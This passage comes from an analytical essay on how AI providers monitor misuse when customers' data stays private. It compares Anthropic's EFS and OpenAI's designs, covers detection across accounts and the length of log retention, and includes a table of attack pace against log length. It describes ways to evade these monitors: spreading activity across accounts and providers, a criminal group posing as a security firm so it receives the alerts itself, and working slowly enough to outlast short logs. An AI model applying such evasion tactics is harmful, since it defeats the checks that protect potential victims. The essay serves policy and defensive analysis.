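Both companies say they want to detect misuse that involves several accounts, but neither seems to have explained whether its monitors compare content from different customers. Cloud providers may divide the evidence further. According to Pogorelec, the cloud provider operates the EFS safeguards on Bedrock and Google's equivalent service, and all the data stays in its environment. An attacker who used both services would split the evidence between Amazon and Google as well as between their customers.

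An attacker needs access to several companies' accounts to exploit this gap, which makes it less serious than the same gap among free accounts. But criminals trade stolen keys, so an attacker may not have to break into each company. One possible solution is an attested program that reads several customers' logs together and releases only alerts. Project Aurora's simulation suggests that pooling data can help even when the data is disguised. A bank might still refuse to let one program process its prompts alongside a competitor's, however good the encryption is.

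### When the customer is the suspect

Alerting the customer works well when an outsider has stolen a key or one employee is misusing the service, but badly when the customer itself is behind the misuse. The hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 claimed to work for security firms, and a criminal group could register a real one. Under EFS, the group's own "security team" would then receive the Safety Case, which would warn the group that it had been caught. The group could keep changing its methods until the alerts stopped.

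OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI also receives a signal, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. In its public descriptions, Anthropic does not make clear whether it receives a copy of each Safety Case, and it mentions no duty for customers to investigate one or report back. Even an honest company might prefer to stay quiet about an employee's misconduct, particularly if no contract or law requires disclosure.

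Anthropic reduces the risk by offering EFS only to eligible organisations, and its request filters can still block dangerous prompts. Checking customers in advance has the same limits here as in the verified access programmes. A legitimate company can also change hands or have a corrupt manager.

OpenAI's signal may not be enough to judge a suspect either. If it indicates a severe hacking risk at a security firm, the firm could be testing a client's systems with permission or attacking someone else's. OpenAI's staff cannot read the prompts to find out, so they have to rely on the automated judgement, ask the firm for evidence or do nothing.

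### Disputed alerts and better detectors

A customer that disagrees with OpenAI's decision can investigate using its own records and then choose what to share. A manufacturer could use them to show that a suspicious request was part of an approved security test. A hospital may find it harder to show that its request was legitimate if the evidence contains many patient records. It would have to remove the private details, get permission to share them or accept the restriction. With anonymous credentials, too, a user may have to reveal private information to contest a decision.

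Under EFS, the hospital's staff can close a false alert if nothing else depends on it. But the request filters may also lead to restrictions, and Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero data retention. If those results counted against an account months later, the customer and Anthropic might both no longer have the text needed to check them.

An employee may be worse off than the company, because an employer who wrongly concludes that they tried to build malware may discipline or fire them. Neither provider describes a way for the employee to appeal, so they would have to rely on the employer's procedures and employment law.

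Private monitoring also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. BEC-Guard's developers used customers' reports to improve their fraud detector, and Facebook adds the results of appeals to its training data. With EFS, the provider's staff cannot read the conversations, and Anthropic does not use them to train models or classifiers.

Customers could still report whether each alert was right. If they marked 950 out of 1,000 alerts as false, Anthropic would learn that precision was 5%, but not which harmless tasks had confused the detector. It would learn nothing about recall, because missed attacks would produce no alerts to mark. Neither company appears to have explained whether it collects even these reports.

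The providers can train their detectors on synthetic attacks, examples that customers volunteer, and data from accounts without these protections. Synthetic attacks may not resemble real ones, and customers have little reason to volunteer their most sensitive cases. Consumer conversations can differ too much from business traffic to be useful for training. A detector trained on few requests from bank security teams may flag too many of them, and the bank's privacy protections would make the cause hard to find.

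### What 30 days adds

Nobody seems to have published how many more attacks a provider can detect with 30 days of logs than with one day or none. The answer depends partly on how quickly attackers work, for example when a monitor needs five telltale requests from an account before it raises an alarm.

| Attacker's pace | One-day log | Seven-day log | 30-day log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five requests in an hour | Detected | Detected | Detected |
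| One request a day | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| One request a week | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| One request every ten days | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Some of the best-known examples belong in the top row. A program can send hundreds of jailbreak variations in minutes, and the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign worked at a similar speed at their peak. One day of logs might have been enough to detect either. Slower operations are a better argument for keeping logs for 30 days. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic's September threat report described an attack on about 50 organisations in which an AI agent kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

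Keeping logs longer also helps a provider investigate after an alert. If Anthropic had deleted the evidence of the 2025 campaign after a day, its ten-day investigation might have found fewer of the accounts and victims. A provider could still investigate without keeping everyone's conversations for a month, by deleting most of them after a day or a week and keeping only those connected to an alert. However, it would lose earlier steps that it had not yet recognised as part of an attack.

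The privacy loss from a longer log is easier to calculate. At a steady rate of use, a 30-day log contains 30 times as many conversations as a one-day log, nearly all of them harmless. The longer log also gives a monitor more chances to see a false pattern in unrelated requests, as Magnet could with a long harmless history.

For customers who had zero data retention this autumn, Anthropic did not keep the records that would show what its filters missed, so it cannot learn much from their use about how keeping logs helps detection. It could instead take confirmed attacks from accounts with full logs and rerun its monitors on them, using only the last day, week or month of data at each point. If Anthropic published the share of attacks detected and the number of harmless accounts flagged in each case, customers could judge whether keeping logs for longer is worth it.
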